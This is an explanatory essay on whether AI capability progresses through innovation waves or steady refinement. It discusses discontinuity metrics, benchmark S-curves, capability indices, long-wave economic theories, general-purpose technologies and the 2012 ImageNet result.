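# Innovation waves or steady refinement: how AI capability progresses

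## What counts as a wave and what as refinement

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can perform. It has grown quickly since about 2012, but people who study it disagree about the shape of that growth. Some describe innovation waves, in which a major new method or technology arrives, then developers improve it and its use spreads. Others describe steady refinement, in which progress comes from many small improvements and from growing inputs such as computing power and data, with no single step far above the trend.

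Whether AI capability improves steadily or in jumps affects how much warning society gets. If it improves steadily, a government can extrapolate from the scores of recent systems to estimate when AI will be able to, say, break into well-defended computer networks. Extrapolation can't give such a date if capability comes in jumps. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the likely course of AI development, writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a jump on the way to human-level AI would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a single deployment matters far more than the rest, and that there are other sudden surprises. Smooth progress can still be too fast for legislatures to keep up with.

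The main dates are mostly agreed. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. From 2020, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-3, developers built large language models, which learn to predict text and pick up other skills in the process. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts them as the first reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding success) to work through a problem at length before answering. Working agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor, followed in 2025 and 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,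 by 2026 one agent had reached the upper end of what a leading test of long tasks could measure.

Timelines leave out small improvements, so the history of any field, including AI, looks like a series of waves on one.

### Methods, scores and effects

"Is AI progress continuous?" combines at least three questions. Continuity of methods means that developers build each system by making small changes to the last. Continuity of measured performance means that scores keep to their earlier trend. Continuity of effects means that the world outside the lab, including jobs, prices and security, changes gradually. People often infer one of these from another, and the inference often fails.

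One recent jump in scores may have come from ordinary improvements rather than a dramatic invention. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text began improving about seven times faster than before. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training while its researchers kept finding mundane improvements. When the company fixed the problem, on this account, two years of those improvements went into one model. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to know that it is true.

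A wave can also fail to show up in a particular measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only text prediction would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

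The practical effect of an improvement can also differ greatly from the size of the score gain. A researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On such a task, an improvement from 20% to 70% changes almost nothing, while one from 97% to 99% may change a whole occupation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the opposite case of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and raising it further adds comparatively little.

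Software can spread gradually even though a developer can copy a finished program onto millions of machines overnight. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Everyone already owns a player that is only slightly worse, so people switch gradually. Easy copying can amplify a jump in quality that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it would create one. AI Impacts grants that human-level software might spread very fast if it appeared while existing software was far behind, though in that case the jump in performance would have come before the spread.

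### Jumps and trend breaks

A discontinuity, as this literature uses the word, is a one-off jump above the earlier trend, and its size is a number of years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. Take the last data point and the rate of progress before it. Work out how many years of progress at that rate the new data point represents. Then subtract the years that actually passed:

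size of jump = (new score − last score) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a test score has been rising 8 points a year and stands at 100. At that rate, it would reach 108 a year later, but a new system scores 124. The extra 16 points equal two years of progress at the old rate, so the score has jumped two years ahead of the trend.

Because this definition subtracts elapsed time, a century's worth of progress after a century with none does not count as a jump. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the score had been rising only 2 points a year, the same 16 extra points would be an eight-year jump. If the slow years reflect a failure to scale up, as in gw's story about OpenAI, the earlier rate understates what the methods of the time allowed, which makes the next advance look larger.

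The size of a discontinuity also depends on how one reads the earlier trend. AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units, had been growing by 2 units a year and reached 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. If one instead reads the earlier growth as a constant percentage (a third of one per cent a year), the same rise represents about 86 years of progress and the discontinuity shrinks to 81 years. The choice makes little difference in this example but can make a large one when the record is short or noisy, so AI Impacts reserves the label "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

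The choice of metric also needs scrutiny, because it can make the same advance look large or small. A new cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton a machine cleans per minute in perfect conditions but barely change the amount a worker cleans in a day. Any metric that starts at zero makes an infinite jump on its first day, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is worth ten years of progress and large if it is worth a hundred. Those thresholds suit a search through the history of ships and explosives but are coarse for AI. The clearest jump that AI Impacts shows in computer chess, in 2007, was worth a little over five years and would not qualify. Neither would the two-year jump in the example above, even though two years is most of the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The number of years is more useful than the label for judging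 how much warning people would get.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. AI Impacts (2015) found one in book production, where the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press appeared. The table continues the earlier example and shows the points gained since the event. In one case, the score jumps by 16 points and then resumes its old pace of 8 points a year. In the other, the score does not jump, but its pace doubles to 16 points a year.

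| Years since the event | Old trend | Jump, then old pace | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 (2 years ahead) | 16 (1 year ahead) |
| 2 | 16 | 32 (2 years ahead) | 32 (2 years ahead) |
| 5 | 40 | 56 (2 years ahead) | 80 (5 years ahead) |

A forecaster can adjust for a jump by moving the old trend line up, but after a trend break the old line becomes less accurate every year. The two look alike at first because a single high score fits either. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third data point, when two surprises in a row have made a fluke less likely. A jump and a trend break can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived.

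### S-curves

Scores on a single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, tend to follow an S-curve, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes. They rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten out towards a ceiling. While the test is too hard, every model scores near the floor, which is 25% on four-option multiple choice because guessing earns that much. Scores then rise quickly until the test is too easy to measure further improvement. So a benchmark score can leap while the ability behind it grows at a constant pace.

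Methods may behave in the same way. A new technique starts out awkward, improves quickly once many people work on it, and eventually runs out of easy gains. Whether overall progress looks smooth or stepped depends on how far apart new methods begin. Suppose each method eventually adds 16 points to some score and takes four years to go from 10% to 90% of that gain. If a new method begins every two years, the standard S-curve formula gives a total that rises at between 7.96 and 8.04 points a year, which would look like a straight line on a graph. If a new method begins only every eight years, the pace varies between about 0.4 and 4.4 points a year, and the graph looks like a staircase.

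A straight line on a graph can't show whether progress came in waves or through steady refinement, because a dozen overlapping waves would also produce one. It does count against the idea that one method contributed far more than those just before and after it. Telling whether the line consists of a few inventions or thousands of adjustments requires measuring what each change contributed.

S-curves are also hard to use for forecasting, because the early part looks like exponential growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit one to its own data because, when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

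### Four ways of measuring progress

The discussion so far has assumed that AI capability has a score worth plotting, which Lewis doubts. He argues that we can usually use existing measures to rank two models, but not to determine how far apart they are, because equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in capability. This is a serious objection to much talk of acceleration, and it applies more strongly to some of the following measures than to others.

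**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining and before any later training. The model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so that model's perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicts data well can also compress it well, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding AI's advances.

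The main weakness is that loss measures only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that produced o3's advantage over GPT-4o. Comparisons between companies are also risky because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If a model gives the right word a probability of one quarter, that word contributes a loss of 1.39 as a single token. If the word is split into two tokens with a probability of one half each, the average loss per token falls to 0.69, although the model is no better at guessing the word. Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI's published figures rest on a sample from its own code, which it concedes is small, according to Don't Worry About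 the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, the standard S-curve between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With α set to 1, a one-unit gain in capability centred on that point lifts the score from 38% to 62%, while the same gain near the ceiling lifts it only from 95% to 98%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit all the results best. Dates and computing power play no part in the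 fit, so if the resulting capabilities rise in a straight line, the method has not put the line there by assuming a trend over time. Epoch AI has used a close relative of the equation for a mathematics index, in which D is the difficulty of a single question.

The index has no natural zero or unit, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. It also reduces ability to one number, and a model built for coding may do better on coding tests, and worse on visual ones, than that number predicts. Lewis's deeper objection is that the distances between models come from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted or stretched, and that benchmark designers choose tasks that current models can almost do. Some of the apparent pattern in the models could therefore come from the tests.

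**The time horizon**, METR's measure, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The 50% rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

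The measure is intuitive but quite imprecise. METR (2026) reports that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also found that performance falls on less structured, "messy" tasks.

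On a graph, the time horizon curves steeply upwards while the ECI rises gently. Lewis regards them as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and Ho and colleagues give a conversion in which one unit of capability on their original scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Measuring a jump in years of progress at the old rate gives the same answer on either axis, provided the old trend is converted too. If capability climbs half a unit a year, a sudden extra unit is a two-year jump. On the time-horizon axis, the same event is a fortyfold leap above a trend that multiplies by about 6.3 a year, which is also two years. The choice of axis doesn't settle whether the old trend would have continued.

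**Compute-equivalent gain** measures an improvement in method by how much computing it saves. If a new training recipe needs one unit of computing to reach the performance that previously took three, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Different kinds of improvement, such as cleaner data and a better network design, can then be compared on the same scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses this approach to compare six years of data improvements (a factor of 12.0) with six years of model improvements (3.7).

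Those factors are for one fairly small training budget. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of computing used, usually growing with it. A technique that looks minor in a small experiment may produce a large gain in the largest training runs, so the same technique can look like refinement or a breakthrough depending on the scale at which it is measured. The ratio also has a finite value only if an older method could have reached the same performance with enough computing.

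## Long waves and general-purpose technologies

The idea that technology arrives in waves began about a century ago with the study of prices. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev gathered long records of prices, wages, interest rates, trade and industrial output, mostly for England and France, and found a rise and fall much slower than the ordinary business cycle. Economists call this a long wave, a proposed cycle of roughly 40 to 60 years in economic growth. Later writers linked it to clusters of new technology.

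A newer theory is about individual technologies, such as electricity, that spread through most of the economy, rather than about cycles. People who call AI a new industrial revolution or compare it with electricity are borrowing from one theory or the other.

### Kondratiev's prices and Schumpeter's innovators

Kondratiev fitted a smooth curve to each data series to represent its long-run trend, then subtracted the curve from the actual figures. He replaced each year's remainder with the average of the remainders for the nine years centred on it, which smoothed away business cycles of about that length. Hecht (2023) repeated these steps on the original data in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*. For English wholesale prices, Kondratiev put the low points at 1789, 1849 and 1896 and the high points at 1814, 1873 and 1920. The peaks are 59 and 47 years apart, an average of 53.

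Kondratiev thought the waves arose from within capitalism itself, not from inventions. He held that wars, gold discoveries and new technologies depended on economic conditions.

Joseph Schumpeter, whose *Business Cycles* (1939) made the waves famous, saw innovation as their main cause. Kuznets (1940) summarised his argument in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles* before criticising it. In this account, few people can push a truly new product or method past the obstacles in its way, but once one of them succeeds, many others can copy. As they do, credit expands, and prices and interest rates rise. Eventually prices and costs shift so much that nobody can plan sensibly, so new ventures slow down and the economy settles at a higher level than before. Speculation and bad forecasts can turn this settling into a depression.

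Schumpeter expected economic cycles of different lengths because innovations differ in size. He settled on three cycles, lasting about 40 months, nine years and fifty years. Kuznets drew up a chronology of the longest cycles, which Schumpeter checked. The first wave, from 1787 to 1842, was based on cotton textiles, iron and steam power, and the second, from 1842 to 1897, on railways. A third began in 1897 with electricity and the motor car. An innovation wave, in this original sense, is a rare major innovation followed by decades of copying and improvement.

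Kuznets objected that a shortage of talent explains why there are few pioneers but not why they would all act at once. When imitators take up one innovation, the pioneer is free to start another in a different industry. Innovations would then flow in a continuous stream, which the imitators would enlarge.

Kuznets considered two ways to repair Schumpeter's theory. The first is to define an innovation as a change so disruptive that no other can succeed until the economy has adjusted, but that makes the theory true by definition. The second is that inventions themselves might come in bunches, in which case the explanation lies in science and engineering and has little to do with entrepreneurs. The second is more promising, because many inventions can depend on one missing part, such as a cheap engine or a cheap chip, and appear together once somebody supplies it. But that is a claim about particular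 technologies, and it gives no reason to expect a bunch every fifty years.

### Too few waves to test

A half-century cycle is hard to confirm. Kondratiev's longest price records, for England and the United States, covered only about two and a half cycles. The economist van Ewijk later treated three cycles as the minimum for spectral analysis, which measures how closely a record matches waves of each length. According to Hecht, van Ewijk found a long wave mostly in prices up to 1930 and could not confirm it in records that ran to 1977.

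Kondratiev's smoothing may also have created false waves. His last step was a moving average, and Eugen Slutsky, who worked under him in Moscow, proved that a moving average of purely random numbers can rise and fall in regular-looking waves. A nine-year average of unrelated random numbers completes a wave about every 13 years, which is too short to explain fifty-year waves by itself. But a high price one year usually means a high price the next, and Hecht's rerun shows this persistence in the detrended figures. Persistence can make accidental waves much longer.

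Scholars also disagree about when the waves happened. Kondratiev dated the first English price peak to 1814, the year of the highest raw figure, although his own smoothed series peaks in 1803. Hu, Liu and Gao (2023), in *The Periodization and Analytical Framework of Economic Long Waves*, compare eleven scholars' dates. One scholar ends the second wave's upswing in 1850 and another in 1885, a gap of more than half a cycle. Hu and colleagues' own dating has six waves, with the latest beginning with a downswing in 2008 and turning upwards in the 2030s.

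Some defenders of long waves have replied with better statistics. Hecht applied a model that splits each series into a trend and several cycles at once, without a moving average, and estimates each cycle's length. Across 16 of Kondratiev's series the long cycle averaged 49 years, though it was 39 years for English cast iron and 59 for French bonds. This agreement is weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would provide, because English wages, prices and interest rates all passed through the same wars and booms. The model also includes a long cycle from the start, so it is better at estimating the cycle's length than at testing whether the cycle exists.

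Records from earlier centuries would supply more cycles. Studies of European prices before 1790 give average cycle lengths from 36 to 64 years, although Hecht found no fifty-year cycle in English wheat prices between 1600 and 1790. But finding fifty-year waves in sixteenth-century prices would be a problem for Schumpeter's version of the theory, because steam engines and railways could not have caused them.

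Other defenders reject the statistical test. In *Historical Approach to the Analysis of Business Cycles*, Schumpeter (1951) argued that a set of time series states a problem but does little to solve it. He wanted a large collection of industry histories showing how particular firms rose and fell. Kuznets, commenting in the same volume, agreed in principle but doubted that a history of spittoon-making, for example, would be useful unless all such studies followed a common plan. Two later followers of Schumpeter, Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã, called the approach "reasoned history". Hu and colleagues report that Freeman and Louçã expect waves to be irregular because each technological revolution has uneven effects. They may well be right, but forecasters can't use irregular waves to predict when the next one is due.

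### Perez's five surges

Carlota Perez, who worked with Freeman, gave up the term "long wave", largely because of the 1920s (Perez, 2015, *From long waves to great surges*). Schumpeter's dates put that decade in a downswing, yet in the United States it was a boom during which most of the technologies behind the post-war expansion began to spread. Perez concluded that output was the wrong thing to plot, and instead plots how far a set of related technologies, and the ways of working that go with them, has spread through the economy. The result is an S-curve with a break in the middle, which she calls a great surge of development.

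A surge opens with a "big bang", an innovation so impressive that it reveals a field of profitable possibilities. During the installation period that follows, investors pay for experiments and infrastructure, new industries push aside old ones, and enthusiasm grows into a mania. The mania ends in a financial crash and a recession, which has lasted from two to thirteen years. By then enough of the technology is in place to transform the rest of the economy, and deployment begins. Governments write new rules, industrial firms take the lead from financiers, and broad prosperity follows. Finally, markets fill up, productivity gains shrink, and technologies that have been developing at the margins come together in the next surge.

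| Big bang | Technologies | Mania | Crash and recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, Arkwright's mill | Early industrial machinery | Canals | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
| 1829, the *Rocket* locomotive | Steam and railways | Railways | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875, Carnegie's steel plant | Steel and heavy engineering | Infrastructure in Argentina, Australia and the US | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
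| 1908, Ford's Model T | Oil, cars and mass production | The 1920s boom | From 1929 | Post-war boom |
| 1971, Intel's microprocessor | Information technology | Internet, then housing and finance | 2000–03 and from 2008 | Not yet clear |

The gaps between big bangs are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so the sequence repeats at irregular intervals. Perez accepts this and argues that the regularity lies in the type of process. Her scheme is a useful way to organise history, and it explains how a crash can come in the middle of a technology's spread. It is limited as evidence because there are only five cases and Perez chose the dates herself. It is also flexible enough to fit many different histories. The third surge had several crashes, mostly outside the leading countries, and the fifth has had two.

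### Technologies with many users

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed a theory that doesn't depend on cycles. They defined a general-purpose technology by three features: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern restate this definition in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). The last feature separates a general-purpose technology from a product that merely sells well. A better microprocessor makes existing computers faster, and it also gives makers of cars and medical scanners a reason to design things that were impossible before.

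Those inventions then encourage further improvements to the technology. A better chip raises the payoff from inventing new uses for chips, and demand from those uses makes it worthwhile to improve the chip again. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2019) gives the example of video games, an industry that cheap microchips made possible. Games needed better graphics, which spurred the development of graphics processors. Other sectors then adopted these processors for heavy parallel calculation, and they helped make modern neural networks practical.

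Both sides invest too little in this loop when left to themselves. Suppose a chipmaker can develop a better chip for $10 million. It would earn an extra $7 million from sales, while carmakers and hospitals would gain $8 million from the new products they could build. The total benefit is $15 million, but the chipmaker would lose $3 million, so it does not go ahead. A hospital-software firm has the same problem. Its new product would raise demand for chips, which would lead to better chips for every other user, but the firm would receive almost none of that benefit.

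The same technology can therefore take off or stall, depending on what its makers and users expect of each other. If users wait for a better chip while the chipmaker waits for more users, little happens. If both expect progress, each has a reason to invest, and the expectation comes true. So a technology's rate of improvement depends on its customers as well as on the supply of ideas.

Critics find the category of general-purpose technology too loose. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists some of the technologies that researchers have placed in it, including the electric dynamo, a method of recombining DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. The paper draws on work by Bekar and colleagues, who distinguish a technology with many uses from one that is widely used. A tool might have applications in fifty industries and still account for a tiny share of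 the work in each. Bekar and colleagues also require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitute, but not that it raise productivity across the whole economy. The deeper problem is that nobody can confirm that a technology is pervasive until it has spread, and by then the label is least useful for forecasting.

### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The best-known case of slow spread is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand within reach of the shaft. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

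The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new layouts, new skills and often new buildings, so an owner with a serviceable steam-powered plant had little reason to hurry. Motors kept improving in the meantime, but according to Klinger and colleagues, American factories began to realise the benefits of electric power only when they reorganised around small motors, decades after electricity arrived.

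Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described how such a reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on retraining staff, redesigning its work and building up data. Official statistics include the hours spent on this effort but omit most of what it produces, because the firm doesn't sell its improved organisation. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. When the reorganisation later pays off, measured productivity is too high, because the effort was never recorded as an investment and the whole payoff looks like a gain in efficiency. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

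In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and reorganise the work around a new technology. In the third year, all 100 go back to production and make 115 units.

| | Counted output | Uncounted investment | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2, each | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
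| Year 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 | 111 |

In the first two years, measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are creating something worth 10 units a year. In the third year, it is 15% above its starting level. Some of that gain is an ordinary return on the 20 units invested earlier. If a normal return, including an allowance for wear, is 20% a year, the investment accounts for 4 of the 15 extra units and better technology for the other 11.

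The J-curve means that weak early productivity figures do not show whether a technology will succeed or fail. If the reorganisation in the example had achieved nothing, the figures for the first two years would be the same. Researchers who use the J-curve to explain disappointing figures therefore need separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investments and that the investments work.

The delays with electricity arose because customers had to reorganise, but Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that the delays with AI have the same source. They argue that the main bottleneck with AI has been on the supply side, where producers must first obtain data, hardware and skilled staff. AI could face both problems at once, and they call for different remedies. More data centres would ease a shortage of computing power, but they would not change how a hospital works.

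### Where AI belongs

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) places AI within the information technology revolution that began in 1971. She calls AI a revolutionary technology because she expects it to transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. A technological revolution, as she defines it, requires a set of linked innovations, usually including a cheap input that everybody uses and a new infrastructure. AI runs on the microprocessors and the internet of the existing revolution. She compares it with plastics, which entered nearly every industry midway through the age of mass production without starting a new age. She allows that AI could help prepare a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

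Others see AI as the start of a new era. Klinger and colleagues note that people name economic eras after their core technologies, and that some already speak of a "Second Machine Age" driven by AI. The timetable from Hu and colleagues is compatible with this view. It places the years since 2008 in a downswing, and one school of long-wave theory expects fundamental innovations to cluster in downswings, when old technologies no longer earn good profits. But the timetable rests on the disputed dating, so it adds little support.

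The disagreement matters for policy. In Perez's account, governments stand back and let investors experiment in the early decades of a revolution, while the later decades require new institutions to steer the technology towards wider benefit. Her theory therefore implies that governments should steer AI now if it belongs to a revolution that is already fifty years old, but would seem to favour more patience if AI is starting a new one.

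Cockburn and colleagues classify AI differently, as a new method of invention. They take the idea from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. Breeders could use the technique behind hybrid corn repeatedly to make varieties for different places. Similarly, optical lenses improved spectacles but also opened up new fields of science through microscopes and telescopes. Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could do the same wherever research depends on classification and prediction. One of their examples is a company that predicts which molecules might work as drugs.

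A method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Genetically engineered mice, for example, changed biomedical research but have no obvious use in aerospace. Deep learning may be both, as digital computing was, and Cockburn and colleagues concede that economists understand such combinations poorly. The difference matters for the pace of progress because an ordinary general-purpose technology makes inventing more rewarding, while a method of invention also makes it easier. If the method works on AI research itself, AI could speed up its own improvement.

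Vannuccini and Prytkova reject the general-purpose label and describe AI as a large technical system, closer to the internet than to an electric motor. Part of their case was that few firms used it. In the US information sector, AI jobs made up 2.4% of postings in 2019, and in 2017 only 2.8% of American firms were using or testing machine learning. Adoption has since risen far above those levels. They also treated each neural network as tied to a single task, but one language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

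Their structural argument has held up better. AI consists of algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem, and different customers want improvements in different parts. Makers of self-driving cars want more accurate algorithms and chips that use less energy. Drug companies want algorithms they can explain and access to medical data. Improvements in one part depend on improvements in the others, so it is hard to tell where an advance began. Anyone counting AI breakthroughs may therefore credit a new algorithm with gains that also required better chips and more data.

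Klinger and colleagues used research papers to test whether deep learning fits the label of a general-purpose technology. They took about 134,000 papers, almost all in computer science, from the preprint server arXiv and used software that groups related words to pick out some 15,000 on deep learning. Deep learning's share of papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, which they took as a sign of rapid development. Its share rose in virtually every branch of computer science, which they took as a sign of pervasiveness. They used citations to judge whether it prompted further inventions, and found that in most branches deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers.

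Deep learning passed all three tests, but the tests are indirect. A research fashion could produce the same growth in papers and the same citations even if the technique were not improving. A technique can also spread within computer science without spreading across the economy. The study does document one stage of an innovation wave, in which researchers in many fields quickly adopted deep learning after its striking success in image recognition in 2012.

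The example of electricity suggests that even long hindsight may not settle where AI belongs. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology. In Schumpeter's chronology, electricity and the motor car help launch the wave of 1897. Perez treats electricity as one branch of the steel age, arguing that electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. These writers largely agree about what electricity did and when, but differ over how to group it with other inventions.

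### What the theories predict

Kondratiev plotted prices and output, Perez plots the spread of technologies and working practices, and the J-curve describes measured productivity. None of these theories tracks AI capability. An economy can go through a mania, a crash and a golden age while benchmark scores rise in a straight line, and productivity can stay flat for years while the underlying technology improves quickly. Evidence that AI is an economic wave is therefore of little use in predicting whether the next model will jump ahead of the trend.

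Perez argues that AI belongs to the information technology revolution, whose main crashes came in 2000 and 2008. If she is right, broad prosperity could follow without another crash of the same kind. If AI is instead the start of a new surge, her pattern implies that a mania and a crash still lie ahead. In that case, a collapse in AI investment would not show that the technology had failed, since railways and cars both spread much further after their crashes. General-purpose technology theory predicts, without giving dates, that a technology's largest economic benefits come long after its arrival and that it improves faster as paying users multiply.

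The theories also don't force a choice between waves and steady refinement. Continuing improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, and Perez's surges consist mostly of the decades after the big bang. The first microprocessor opened a new field in 1971, but it took thousands of later improvements before chips could run the internet, let alone a language model. Anyone who calls AI a general-purpose technology therefore already accepts a large role for refinement. An economic theory of waves can't settle the open question of how much of the total gain came from the opening invention and how much from the improvements that followed.

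## The case that AI advances by rare breakthroughs

Both sides of this debate accept that most AI research consists of small improvements. People who think AI advances by rare breakthroughs argue that every method has a limit, which small improvements bring the field closer to but only a different method can get past. If so, years of smooth progress would be a poor guide to the next advance, because the forecaster would be extrapolating from a method that is close to its limit.

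### Paradigms and dominant designs

The idea comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. Results that don't fit the framework pile up until some scientists, often young or new to the field, adopt a different one. Astronomers before Copernicus could improve their predictions by adding circles to an Earth-centred model of the planets, but adding circles could not turn it into a Sun-centred model.

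The economist Giovanni Dosi applied this idea to engineering in 1982. He defined a technological paradigm as a shared way of solving a class of technical problems, and a technological trajectory as the path of improvement that engineers follow within it. Makers of vacuum tubes, the glass valves in early radios and computers, learned to make them smaller and longer-lasting. But the transistor did the same job by a different physical principle, so improving tubes would never have produced one. Dosi added that a paradigm focuses engineers so strongly that they tend to overlook alternatives.

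Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman (1990) described the idea as a cycle and tested it on decades of records from the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. A breakthrough begins an "era of ferment", in which rival versions of the new technology compete with each other and with the old one. Most producers then settle on one version, the dominant design, and improve it in small steps until the next breakthrough. In these industries, most of the technical progress came during the eras of ferment, and the breakthrough never became the dominant design in its original form.

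Deep learning fits the cycle fairly well.

| Stage | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest in 2012 |
| Competing designs | Researchers try many kinds of neural network between 2012 and about 2017 |
| Dominant design | The transformer appears in 2017 and spreads from text to images and sound |
| Incremental change | From about 2020, developers enlarge transformers and improve their data and training |

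Researchers soon dropped AlexNet's exact design but kept the approach, as the theory predicts. Anderson and Tushman also distinguished breakthroughs that make existing skills worthless from those that build on them. AlexNet was mostly the first kind, because it could learn the visual features that specialists had spent careers designing by hand. The transformer built on the skills of people who already knew how to train neural networks.

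The scheme also has trouble with the transformer, which may be the design that ended a period of competition or a breakthrough in its own right. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) credit it with most of the efficiency gains they could explain. Reasoning models are no easier to place. If people can assign each advance to whichever stage suits them, the cycle will fit almost any history.

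### ImageNet, 2012

The best historical case for the breakthrough view comes from error rates in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its creators ran the contest yearly from 2010. Each program trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and then made five guesses about each new image. An image counted as an error if none of the five guesses was correct.

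The leading entries in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges and textures in small patches. A fairly simple program then learned to sort the summaries into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network. Such a network slides small filters across the whole image, so it can find a pattern it has learned anywhere in the image. AlexNet learned its own features from the raw pixels, using about 60 million adjustable numbers arranged in eight layers.

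The winning entry, which used some extra training images, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. With only the contest's data, the team's error rate was 16.4%, which is the fairer figure to compare with other years.

| Year | Best error rate, contest data only | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
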